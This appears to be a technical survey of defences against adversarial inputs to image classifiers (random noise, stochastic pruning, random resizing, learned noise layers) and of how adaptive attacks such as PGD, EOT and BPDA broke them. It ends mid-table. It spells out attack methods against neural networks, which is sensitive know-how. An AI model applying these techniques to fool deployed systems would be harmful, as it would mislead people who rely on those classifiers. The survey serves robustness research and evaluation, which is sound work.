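# Noise injection, abstain options and GAN-style procedures as defences against adversarial inputs: their track records

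## Adversarial inputs and how a defence is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most of the research is about image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a right label into a wrong one. This weakness in neural networks has been publicly known since 2013, and people have been proposing defences for about as long.

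Many defences against adversarial inputs use one of three ideas. The first is to add randomness to the model or its input, because a change tuned to one exact function might fail if the function varies with each use. The second is to let the model abstain, because giving no label can be safer than giving a wrong one, and an altered input may look unusual enough to detect. The third is to borrow from the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce realistic data while a discriminator learns to tell it from real data. A network that has learned what real images look like might remove an attacker's changes, or one that has learned to produce attacks might be used in training to make a classifier more robust. Most defences built on these ideas did well in the papers that proposed them and much worse in later tests, so the testing matters as much as the design.

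### One image, and how much an attacker may change

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda so that it looked the same but a network called GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. They computed the gradient of the network's loss (the error score that training lowers) with respect to every colour value in the picture, then shifted each value in the direction that raised the loss. No value moved by more than 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, treat this as the canonical demonstration and show that equally old methods still mislead commercial models that read images.

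Such small changes work partly because their effects add up across many inputs. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε at 0.031 the total rises by about 95 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and typically moves the total by about two times the average weight size. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

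The same arithmetic gave an early reason to doubt noise as a defence. On images of handwritten digits, the paper's undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on images with random noise added left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%. Many later noise defences also add noise when the model is in use, which this experiment did not test.

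The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on the distance measure. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. When values run from 0 to 1, a common ℓ∞ budget is 0.031, which lets the attacker change each colour channel of each pixel by at most about eight of its 256 levels. Papers also write this budget as 8/255 or 8/256.

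The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common ℓ2 budget for 32-by-32 colour images is 0.5, which lets an attacker change every value by a little over two levels or a single value by half its range. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) adjust ℓ2 distance for image size in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, so their budget of 0.005 is on a different scale.

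Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one undefended network for comparison. That network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

That network works on CIFAR-10, one of three datasets that provide most of the evidence. MNIST, the easiest, consists of small images of handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues reach 99.3% clean accuracy on it with a five-layer network. Because each pixel is nearly black or nearly white, a person can still read the digit after a change of 0.25 per pixel. CIFAR-10 is harder. It has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, and their standard network gets 95% of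 them right. ImageNet is much harder still, with larger photographs in a thousand classes, and their standard network's top prediction is right 78.0% of the time.

Testers usually halve the ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, from 8/255 to 4/255. Even so, in *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) finds an average robust accuracy of 46.69% across 30 defended ImageNet models, against 53.44% across 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. A good MNIST result is therefore weak evidence that a defence works on photographs. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it produces a randomly chosen wrong class, since mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much.

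### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker knows, may change and may query. A white-box attacker knows the model and the defence in full, including the architecture, the weights and any extra processing steps. If the defence uses randomness when it runs, this attacker knows the probabilities but not the random values drawn each time. A query-only attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and so has to search by trial and error or build the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. Papers often call both of these methods "black-box" attacks. Zhang and colleagues used the transfer method, with public image models as stand-ins for commercial ones.

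The choice of attack affects the score considerably. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against attacks carried over from other models. Quoting the second figure for a system whose weights are public would overstate its robustness by 18 points.

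### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes the one-step method behind the panda image and repeats it:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
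4. Wherever a value has strayed outside the budget, pull it back to the edge. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2, for anything from ten rounds to several thousand.

For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, y for the true label, L for the loss and Π for the pull-back. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a value that starts at its original level and keeps moving the same way reaches the edge in four steps.

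Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up well for models with informative gradients, but it gives no assurance about other models, which account for much of the later trouble with defences.

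Their defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change δ, within budget, that increases the loss most. The outer minimum represents the trainer, who chooses weights that keep the average loss over the data low despite those changes. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of training images and then trains on the results. Goodfellow and colleagues had done the same with their one-step attack, and switching to PGD made the defence hold up against stronger attackers.

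The defence by Mądry and colleagues has held up unusually well for this field. They reported 46% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47% with their own attacks. RobustBench now lists the method at 44.04%, about two points below the original figure after years of better attacks.

So adversarial training has become the usual empirical baseline, and the baseline has moved up. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, at 8/255, was an adversarially trained network with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, built it using 300 million synthetic images. A few higher figures are in circulation:

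- Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 74.97% for an adversarially trained network of another design, which the leaderboard does not list.
- Bunzel gives the record as 75.28%, for a network with an add-on called MeanSparse. RobustBench puts that network at 73.10%, after an attack that replaced a step lacking a useful gradient with a smooth stand-in (backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA).
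- Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4% for a new output layer on the Bartoldson network. By Wang's own account the layer disrupts gradient attacks, and the figure rests on a test protocol that Wang designed for it.

About 74% is a fair working figure for robust accuracy. Adversarial training takes more computation, with Bartoldson and colleagues putting a training step with a ten-round attack at nine times the computation of an ordinary one. It also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel finds that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models score 7.6 points lower on average on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much data and computing power one adds. People in a small study did no better, because around a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their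 original labels.

### Obfuscated gradients

PGD needs gradients that lead it towards adversarial examples. A defence can make the gradients useless for this without removing any adversarial examples, in which case PGD fails and the measured robust accuracy is misleadingly high. Athalye and colleagues named this condition obfuscated gradients, and found it in seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference. They distinguish three types.

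Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that cannot be differentiated, such as rounding, or because it is numerically unstable. A later example is k-Winners-Take-All, a 2020 defence that keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input switch units on and off, which makes the predictions jump, so the gradient at one input is almost no guide to the model's output for nearby inputs.

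Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness at test time. The gradient changes with each run, so a single run gives an attacker a poor estimate. The attacker can get a better one by averaging over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that repeatedly feed the output of one computation into the next. Unrolled, this loop is equivalent to an extremely deep network, and a gradient passing back through it can become vanishingly small or extremely large.

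Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, all of them cases where a stronger attack fails to do better than a weaker one or an attack that cannot fail does:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
- A query-only attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
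- An attack with no limit on its budget falls short of 100% success. Given unlimited changes, an attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else.
- Random sampling, say of 100,000 points within the budget, turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

These checks take little effort, and any paper claiming robustness ought to report them. However, a defence that passes all five may still be weak for some other reason.

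### Why the attack has to fit the defence

Someone designs an adaptive attack after the defence is fixed, knowing how it works. The alternative is a standard test, such as AutoAttack, the best known. Croce and Hein (2020) assembled it from four different attacks in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, and RobustBench runs it on every entry. AutoAttack is good at catching overstated robustness, and in nine results for randomized defences it always gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure, by more than ten points in seven of them.

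Passing AutoAttack does not prove that a defence is robust. On RobustBench, k-Winners-Take-All scores 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% once the tester adds more restarts. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a more extreme case, in which randomized combinations of networks come close to the best AutoAttack scores but have virtually zero accuracy under adaptive attack. RobustBench does not accept randomized models, so most noise defences have no leaderboard score, and testers have to adapt attacks to them by hand.

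Evaluating a defence by hand does not guarantee a reliable result either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences without needing new techniques, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of a baseline model. Nearly all of these defences had been published with an adaptive evaluation by their own developers. A common fault in those evaluations was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was using a loss function that did not track the attack's success, so even maximizing the loss perfectly might not fool the model.

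Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, and were usually close to plain gradient descent on a better-chosen loss. They conclude that nobody can automate the design of such attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, so a combined score means little without the score for adversarial training alone.

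An attacker can refute a claim of robustness with one successful attack within the threat model the defenders chose. Establishing the claim would require the defenders to show that no such attack can work, which no number of failed attacks can show. Every robust accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper limit, which a later attack may lower.

A lower limit on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof, and at these perturbation sizes, training networks so that their robustness can be proved has reduced their clean accuracy. RobustBench lists one small network trained this way, with a clean accuracy of 44.73%. At 8/255, its measured robust accuracy is 32.64% and its guaranteed robust accuracy is 32.24%, so a stronger attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.4 percentage points.

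## Random pruning and random resizing in 2018

Athalye and colleagues found seven defences with obfuscated gradients at the 2018 ICLR conference and listed two of them under stochastic gradients. One randomly drops neurons in the network, and the other randomly resizes the picture before classification. Both work on a trained network without retraining, and the papers that introduced them reported good results against attackers who knew about the defences. Later attacks reduced the accuracy of both to about zero. Pruning took two attempts to break because the first attack was run against a faulty copy of the defence.

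### Dropping neurons at random

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treat the contest between attacker and defender as a zero-sum game. The best strategy in such a game is generally random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player, such as one who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. This is a reason to think that some random mixture of models beats a fixed one, but not that dropping neurons gives the right mixture.

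Their method treats each layer of the network in turn:

1. Divide the absolute size of each neuron's output by the total for the layer. The result is the neuron's probability p.
2. Make r random draws from the layer with these probabilities. The same neuron can come up more than once.
3. Set every neuron that never came up to zero.
4. Divide the output of each survivor by its chance of coming up at least once, which is 1 − (1 − p)^r.

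The last step, rescaling, keeps each neuron's average output the same as before. In a layer of 100 neurons with 100 draws, a neuron with an average share of the total (p = 0.01) is kept 63% of the time and then multiplied by 1.58. A neuron with a tenth of that share is kept 9.5% of the time and then multiplied by 10.5. One with five times the average share is nearly always kept. The network therefore keeps its strong signals and loses a varying set of weak ones, whereas dropout, an older technique, drops all neurons with equal probability.

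Dhillon and colleagues tried this on a small CIFAR-10 network with 89.8% clean accuracy. Pruning with as many draws as neurons lowered clean accuracy to 83.3%. The table gives accuracy under their iterative attack, with the budget in colour levels out of 256, so four levels is about 0.015.

| Budget (levels) | No pruning | Pruning, attacked directly | Pruning, attack copied from the unpruned network |
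| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

In the last two columns, an attacker who ignored the pruning did 26 points more damage at four levels than one who took it into account. The second attacker should do more damage, and the reversal is a standard sign that there are adversarial examples that following the gradients fails to find. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the gap and attributed it to the noise and computation involved in attacking the pruned network directly, but they did not build a better attack.

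Most of the paper's experiments used a single gradient step, averaged over 100 random draws, but the table also includes a very short iterative attack. Athalye and colleagues' criticism that the paper tested only a single step is therefore not entirely accurate. The iterative attack moved one colour level at a time, so at a budget of four levels it took four steps, with ten draws for each. Computing time was an obstacle, since 100 draws for a batch of 512 images took about 0.6 hours on eight GPUs.

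Dhillon and colleagues also tried other kinds of randomness, including dropout, random pruning of weights, and Gaussian noise of fixed strength on the weights or the neurons' outputs. None of these helped much, and the researchers left open why pruning neurons should work when the others did not. In later defences, the strength of the noise was learned during training.

### Resizing and padding at random

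Iterative attacks build up a change to an image in many small steps, which can fit the change so closely to one network that it fails on another. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reasoned that a slight resize might also spoil such a change, and that an attacker who did not know the resize in advance could not allow for it.

The random resizing defence takes an image 299 pixels square, resizes it to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel square, filling the rest with zeros. An image of 330 pixels has four possible positions, and one of 299 pixels has 1,089. Across all sizes, there are 12,528 combinations of size and position.

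The tests used ImageNet pictures that all the networks classified correctly, so every undefended network started from 100%. With the random layers in front, a network called Inception-v3 still got 97.3% right. Xie and colleagues then tried three attackers: one who did not know about the random layers, one who attacked a single fixed pattern, and one who attacked a fixed set of 21 patterns at once. These are the accuracies for Inception-v3 with the defence on:

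| Attack | Defence unknown | One pattern | 21 patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step, budget 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner (iterative) | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

When combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence kept 86.1% accuracy against the 21-pattern Carlini-Wagner attack. Xie and colleagues considered attacking all the patterns together, but wrote that this was "computationally impossible" and "may not even converge".

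The combined version also came second of 107 defences in a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, with a score of 0.924. Adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. The organizers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), notes that the entry needed no extra training and very little computation. But the competition ran the same adversarial images against every defence, so none were tailored to this one. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) likewise criticizes the original paper for not testing an attacker who made full use of the transformations.

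In the second table, the one-step attack did far more damage than the iterative one, which is another warning sign. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the iterative Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. Its images are only just misclassified, so a small resize can easily make the model classify them correctly again.

The Carlini-Wagner version of the 21-pattern attack cut accuracy to 0.6% on its own patterns, but only to 62.9% on fresh ones. This suggests that the attack had overfitted to its 21 patterns, much as a model overfits to a tiny training set.

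### Averaging over the randomness

More data usually reduces overfitting, and expectation over transformation (EOT) provides it by drawing new random patterns at every step. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* for physical objects, where the attacker cannot choose the camera angle or the lighting. They 3D-printed a turtle with altered colours, and an ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. A defence's random choices pose the same problem, since the attacker cannot choose those either. The turtle paper appeared four months before the resizing paper.

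Let T be the distribution of random transformations, t one draw from it, and y′ the wrong label the attacker wants. EOT looks for an altered image x′, within the budget, that makes y′ likely on average:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y' \mid t(x'))\big]$$

To climb towards this maximum the attacker needs the gradient of an average. Writing f for the quantity inside the brackets, the gradient is

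$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The first two expressions are equal because an average over 12,528 patterns is a sum in which each term is multiplied by that pattern's probability. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and constant multipliers carry through. The attacker can therefore average the gradients for k random patterns instead of using all the patterns at once. This estimate has no systematic error, and more draws make it steadier. The equality requires the probabilities to be the same for every image, which is true of random resizing but not of pruning, where the probabilities depend on how strongly each neuron responds.

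A small example shows roughly how many draws an attacker needs. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1, and the defence's randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and a single draw has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging ten draws cuts the noise to 5/√10, or about 1.6, and gives the right sign 74% of the time. Averaging a hundred cuts it to 0.5 and gives the right sign 98% of the time.

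An attack has to average the noisy gradients while it runs. Tramèr and colleagues warn against running many attacks with noisy gradients and averaging their results, because each attack may fail for the same reason.

### What the later attacks found

Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to random resizing on Inception-v3, with a budget of 0.031. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, and the network assigned every image to the wrong class that the attackers had randomly chosen for it. They compared this with the original paper's lowest figure, 32.8%, which came from the one-step attack at a larger budget of 10/255, or 0.039. The original paper's iterative attack had left accuracy at 62.9%, so the fall was even bigger on a like-for-like comparison. They report a result for the random layers on an ordinary network, but not for the combination with adversarial training that had done best in the competition.

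A random defence can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues favoured the defender by counting an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Under this rule, an image that fools the model on 90% of runs counts as a success only 35% of the time, and one that fools it on 99% of runs counts 90% of the time. An accuracy of 0.0% therefore means that the altered images fooled the network under almost any resize. A real attacker may need to fool the model only once and can resubmit an image until that happens, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*.

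The widely known figures from Athalye and colleagues' attack on pruning are wrong. The attackers averaged ten draws at each step and reported 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where the original paper had 76.7%, and 0% at 0.031. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%. However, they had written their own version of pruning, and a flaw in it made the defence weaker than it really was. Dhillon and Carlini, who was one of the attackers, corrected the result in 2020 in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. The EOT attack was not effective against a correct version.

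Dhillon and Carlini then broke the correct version with BPDA. They ran the pruning as normal to get the network's output but left it out when computing gradients, and accuracy at 0.031 dropped to 0.1%. Pruning therefore fails almost as badly as the 2018 paper reported, but because of BPDA rather than EOT.

The condition on EOT offers a likely reason. When a weak neuron survives pruning, the rescaling raises it to nearly the same value however weak it was. If the attacker differentiates that step as written, the neuron's gradient in any single run is close to zero. Changing the image mostly affects how often the neuron survives, and the gradient of a single run doesn't include that effect. Averaging more runs gives a steadier estimate of the wrong quantity. Leaving pruning out of the gradient avoids the problem, because a neuron's average output after pruning equals its output before pruning.

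This would also help answer the question Dhillon and colleagues left open. In the methods that did not help (dropout, weight pruning and fixed Gaussian noise), the probabilities do not depend on the image, so an attacker can get the correct gradient by averaging over random draws. Pruning neurons may have looked better only because it was harder to differentiate.

### How little randomness there was

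Breaking the resizing defence took even less averaging than Athalye and colleagues had used. Their attack ran for 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradients per image. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated it in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) with 200 steps and one draw per step, and it still succeeded on every image. Those 200 draws cover at most 1.6% of the 12,528 patterns, which had seemed too many for a full attack to be feasible.

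One draw per step can work because the noise averages out over the steps. In the example above, a single draw points the right way only 58% of the time, but after 100 steps the pixel has moved in the right direction more than 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues also got 100% success against pruning with one draw per step, but their appendix shows they used the 2018 attackers' set-up, so that result probably has the same flaw.

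In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), Xie and co-authors also used random resizing in an attack. They resized and padded the image at random during the attack's steps so that the result would transfer better to other networks. This worked better than the other transformations they tried, such as rotation and flipping.

Gao and colleagues also make a more general argument against defences of this kind. Random resizing cannot protect a network that gives the same answer however the picture is resized. They illustrate this with two classes of points on a line, centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can move a point by 1, and the defence adds random noise with a mean and standard deviation of 1.

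| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct points that survive attack | All points that survive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise added, classifier refitted | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Refitted, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues use the third column, which suggests that noise increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, and that restoring the accuracy loses the robustness. The last column, which follows from their formulas, is less favourable to the defence. It shows that robust accuracy as a share of all points doesn't change. The noise only makes the network misclassify some fragile points before any attack, which removes them from the third column's count. On this argument, it was a bad sign that random resizing reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, because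 it meant that the network already coped with resizing.

A later defence, BaRT, added more randomness by applying a random selection from 25 kinds of image transformation in random order. Its developers claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and nobody broke it for about three years. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, the original test had used a poor approximation of the transformations' gradients, and an attack using the exact gradients was much stronger.

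*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, advises against relying on a large number of random patterns for protection, because a change to the input that works on a moderate number of them often works on the rest. It also recommends testing the attack with the randomness fixed first. If the attack fails even then, it is broken. Once it succeeds, the tester can gradually bring the randomness back and see how the success rate changes.

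EOT is now a routine check for random defences, but testers still differ in how many draws they use. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that increasing the draws per step from five to twenty lowered a random defence's accuracy by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from ten to twenty draws accounted for 6.34 of those points, so more draws would probably lower the accuracy further. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.10% accuracy for a randomized CIFAR-10 network under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, which is higher than the top RobustBench entry. That test used five draws per step, so it is worth repeating with twenty or more before relying on the figure.

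## Noise layers with learned strength, and noise against query-only attackers

Dhillon and colleagues tried Gaussian noise of fixed strength as an alternative to pruning, but gained little from it. Other researchers trained the network with noise, and some learned its strength during training. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, show why training with noise matters. They added noise to the weights of an already trained CIFAR-10 network. A standard deviation of 0.01 gave no extra robustness, and 0.02 reduced accuracy to chance. A network trained with the noise tolerated a standard deviation of 0.07 and became more robust, though its clean accuracy fell.

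### Three ways to build noise in

Several different networks voting together can be more robust than one, but they take up a lot of space: a hundred copies of AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, need 24 GB. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017), Liu, Cheng and colleagues proposed Random Self-Ensemble, which needs only one set of weights. It puts a noise layer before each convolutional layer, and each noise layer adds fresh Gaussian noise to its input, so a single network acts as an unlimited number of slightly different ones. According to *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), training draws new noise at each step and otherwise proceeds as usual, without adversarial examples. At test time the network classifies the image several times, adds up the class probabilities and picks the class with the highest total.

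The designers of Random Self-Ensemble set the noise strength by hand. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, made it something the network learns. For a layer with weights v₁ to v_N, their defence uses

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i,\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1N\sum_{i}(v_i-\mu)^2$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights, so α gives the size of the noise as a fraction of σ. Each layer has one α, which starts at 0.25 and is trained like any other parameter. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) also covers versions with a separate α for each channel or each element, and a version that adds the noise to a layer's outputs.

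Left to ordinary training, α shrinks almost to zero. A second-order approximation of the average loss shows why:

$$\mathbb E\big[L(v+\alpha\eta)\big]\;\approx\;L(v)+\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial v_i^2}$$

The first-order term averages to zero because the noise is as often positive as negative. Near a minimum of the loss, the curvature terms add up to a positive number, so any noise raises the loss on clean images and gradient descent reduces the noise strength. Adversarial training includes attacked images in the loss, so noise that weakens the attack can lower the loss.

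Rakin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small network, at a budget of 8/255. The figures for plain adversarial training are calculated from the gains they report over it.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, learned noise | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, no noise | about 83.8% | about 39.1% |
| Adversarial training, noise off while making the attacks | 71.0% | 18.1% |
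| Adversarial training, noise on throughout | 84.9% | 45.9% |

In the first row, training removed nearly all the noise, leaving no α above 0.01, so the 0% is little evidence about the effect of noise itself. Even in the last row, only five of the 20 layers kept an α above 0.04, all of them near the input. Adversarial training accounts for about 39 of the 46 points of robust accuracy, and the noise for at most 6.8.

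Even the 6.8 is open to doubt, because the PGD attack took seven steps and did not average over the noise. Training used the same kind of attack, so it rewarded any noise that confused that attack, whether or not the noise removed adversarial examples.

The third defence, Adv-BNN, comes from a team that included two of the people behind Random Self-Ensemble. It applies adversarial training to a Bayesian neural network, which learns an average and a spread for every weight and draws a fresh set of weights each time it runs. *Adv-BNN* (2018) reports significant improvements over both plain adversarial training and Random Self-Ensemble on CIFAR-10, part of ImageNet and STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

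### What averaging did to the gains

The attack in the Adv-BNN paper drew one new set of weights at each step. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, instead averaged the gradient over several sets of weights at each step, which is EOT applied to the weights. He also tuned the plain adversarially trained network better than the original paper had. He tested only on STL-10 because the published code for the other datasets had problems, so his test does not cover the CIFAR-10 claim.

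| Network | Clean | Budget 0.035, one draw | Budget 0.035, averaged | Budget 0.07, one draw | Budget 0.07, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The plain network has no randomness, so it needs only one column per budget. Averaging the attack over several draws turns Adv-BNN's lead of 7 points into a deficit of 0.3 at the smaller budget, and its lead of 10.3 into a deficit of 2.2 at the larger one. An attack using one draw per step had been enough to break random resizing, but here it overstated Adv-BNN's robustness even after 150 steps. Training on averaged attacks restored a small lead, which Zimmermann thought might be due to the choice of settings. Adv-BNN kept one advantage in his table,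 since it matched the plain network's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.035 with clean accuracy six points higher.

Dziedzic and Krishnan compared Random Self-Ensemble and Parametric Noise Injection with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using attacks with EOT. Random Self-Ensemble's accuracy was about 10% lower when the attack averaged over ten noise draws than under ordinary PGD, and further draws made little difference. Without adversarial training, Random Self-Ensemble did worse than an adversarially trained network under PGD but better under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Parametric Noise Injection matched plain adversarial training under Carlini-Wagner for most perturbation sizes. Combining Random Self-Ensemble's noise layers with adversarial training gave the best results.

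Their explanation is that a network has far fewer weights than intermediate values, and the weights vary less, so layer outputs can absorb more noise than the weights can. The combination may therefore contain a real gain from noise. They also concluded that EOT had not found fully useful gradients against the noise layers, so a better attack could shrink the gain.

Noise added only to the input fared much worse. An attack optimized over many draws of the noise reduced accuracy to 0%, while one optimized for a single draw left it at about 40% or more. The attackers tried to keep their changes small but had no fixed limit on their size, so the 0% is not comparable with figures at 8/255. They also didn't need to know which kind of noise the network used. In a limited one-step version of the attack, images prepared against Laplace noise left a network with Gaussian noise at 23.8% accuracy, while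 images prepared against Gaussian noise left it at 51.5%. Laplace noise was harder to overcome, so the attack had to make changes that also worked against other kinds of noise.

Some later defences use noise only during training. Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023), in *May the Noise be with you*, calculate how noise in the first layer spreads through the network, and report robustness similar to that of adversarial training without training on adversarial examples. Testing such a network doesn't require EOT, because it always gives the same output for a given input.

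The gradients can still be misleading. In *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network to react as little as possible to random noise, which by design flattens the gradients. At an ℓ2 budget of 10, twenty times the usual one, the network kept 67% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 22% on images made by attacking an undefended network. A transferred attack beating a white-box one is a standard warning sign, so the 67% reflects a failed attack. Even the undefended network kept 20% under this PGD, which suggests that the attack was already weak without the defence.

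### A claim from 2025: stochastic resonance

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, describe their method as combating noise with noise. Stochastic resonance is a signal-processing technique that recovers fine detail from a coarse signal by averaging many slightly disturbed copies. The defence works in four steps:

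1. Shift the image by every whole number of pixels up to d in each direction. With d = 3 this gives 49 copies.
2. Run each copy through the network up to a chosen layer.
3. Shift the resulting feature maps back into line and average them.
4. Run the rest of the network once, on the average.

If the attacker's change affects each shifted copy differently, the effects partly cancel, while the picture's real content lines up. The main version is deterministic, despite its name, so an attacker who knows d knows every shift and can compute exact gradients without EOT.

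The main CIFAR-10 test adds the method to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. "Aware" means that the attack took gradients through all the shifted copies.

| Attack at 8/255 | Adversarial training alone | With resonance, attacker unaware | With resonance, attacker aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.4% | 55.2% | 52.4% |
| Worst of four attacks per image | 45.9% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
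| AutoAttack | 44.1% | 49.8% | – |

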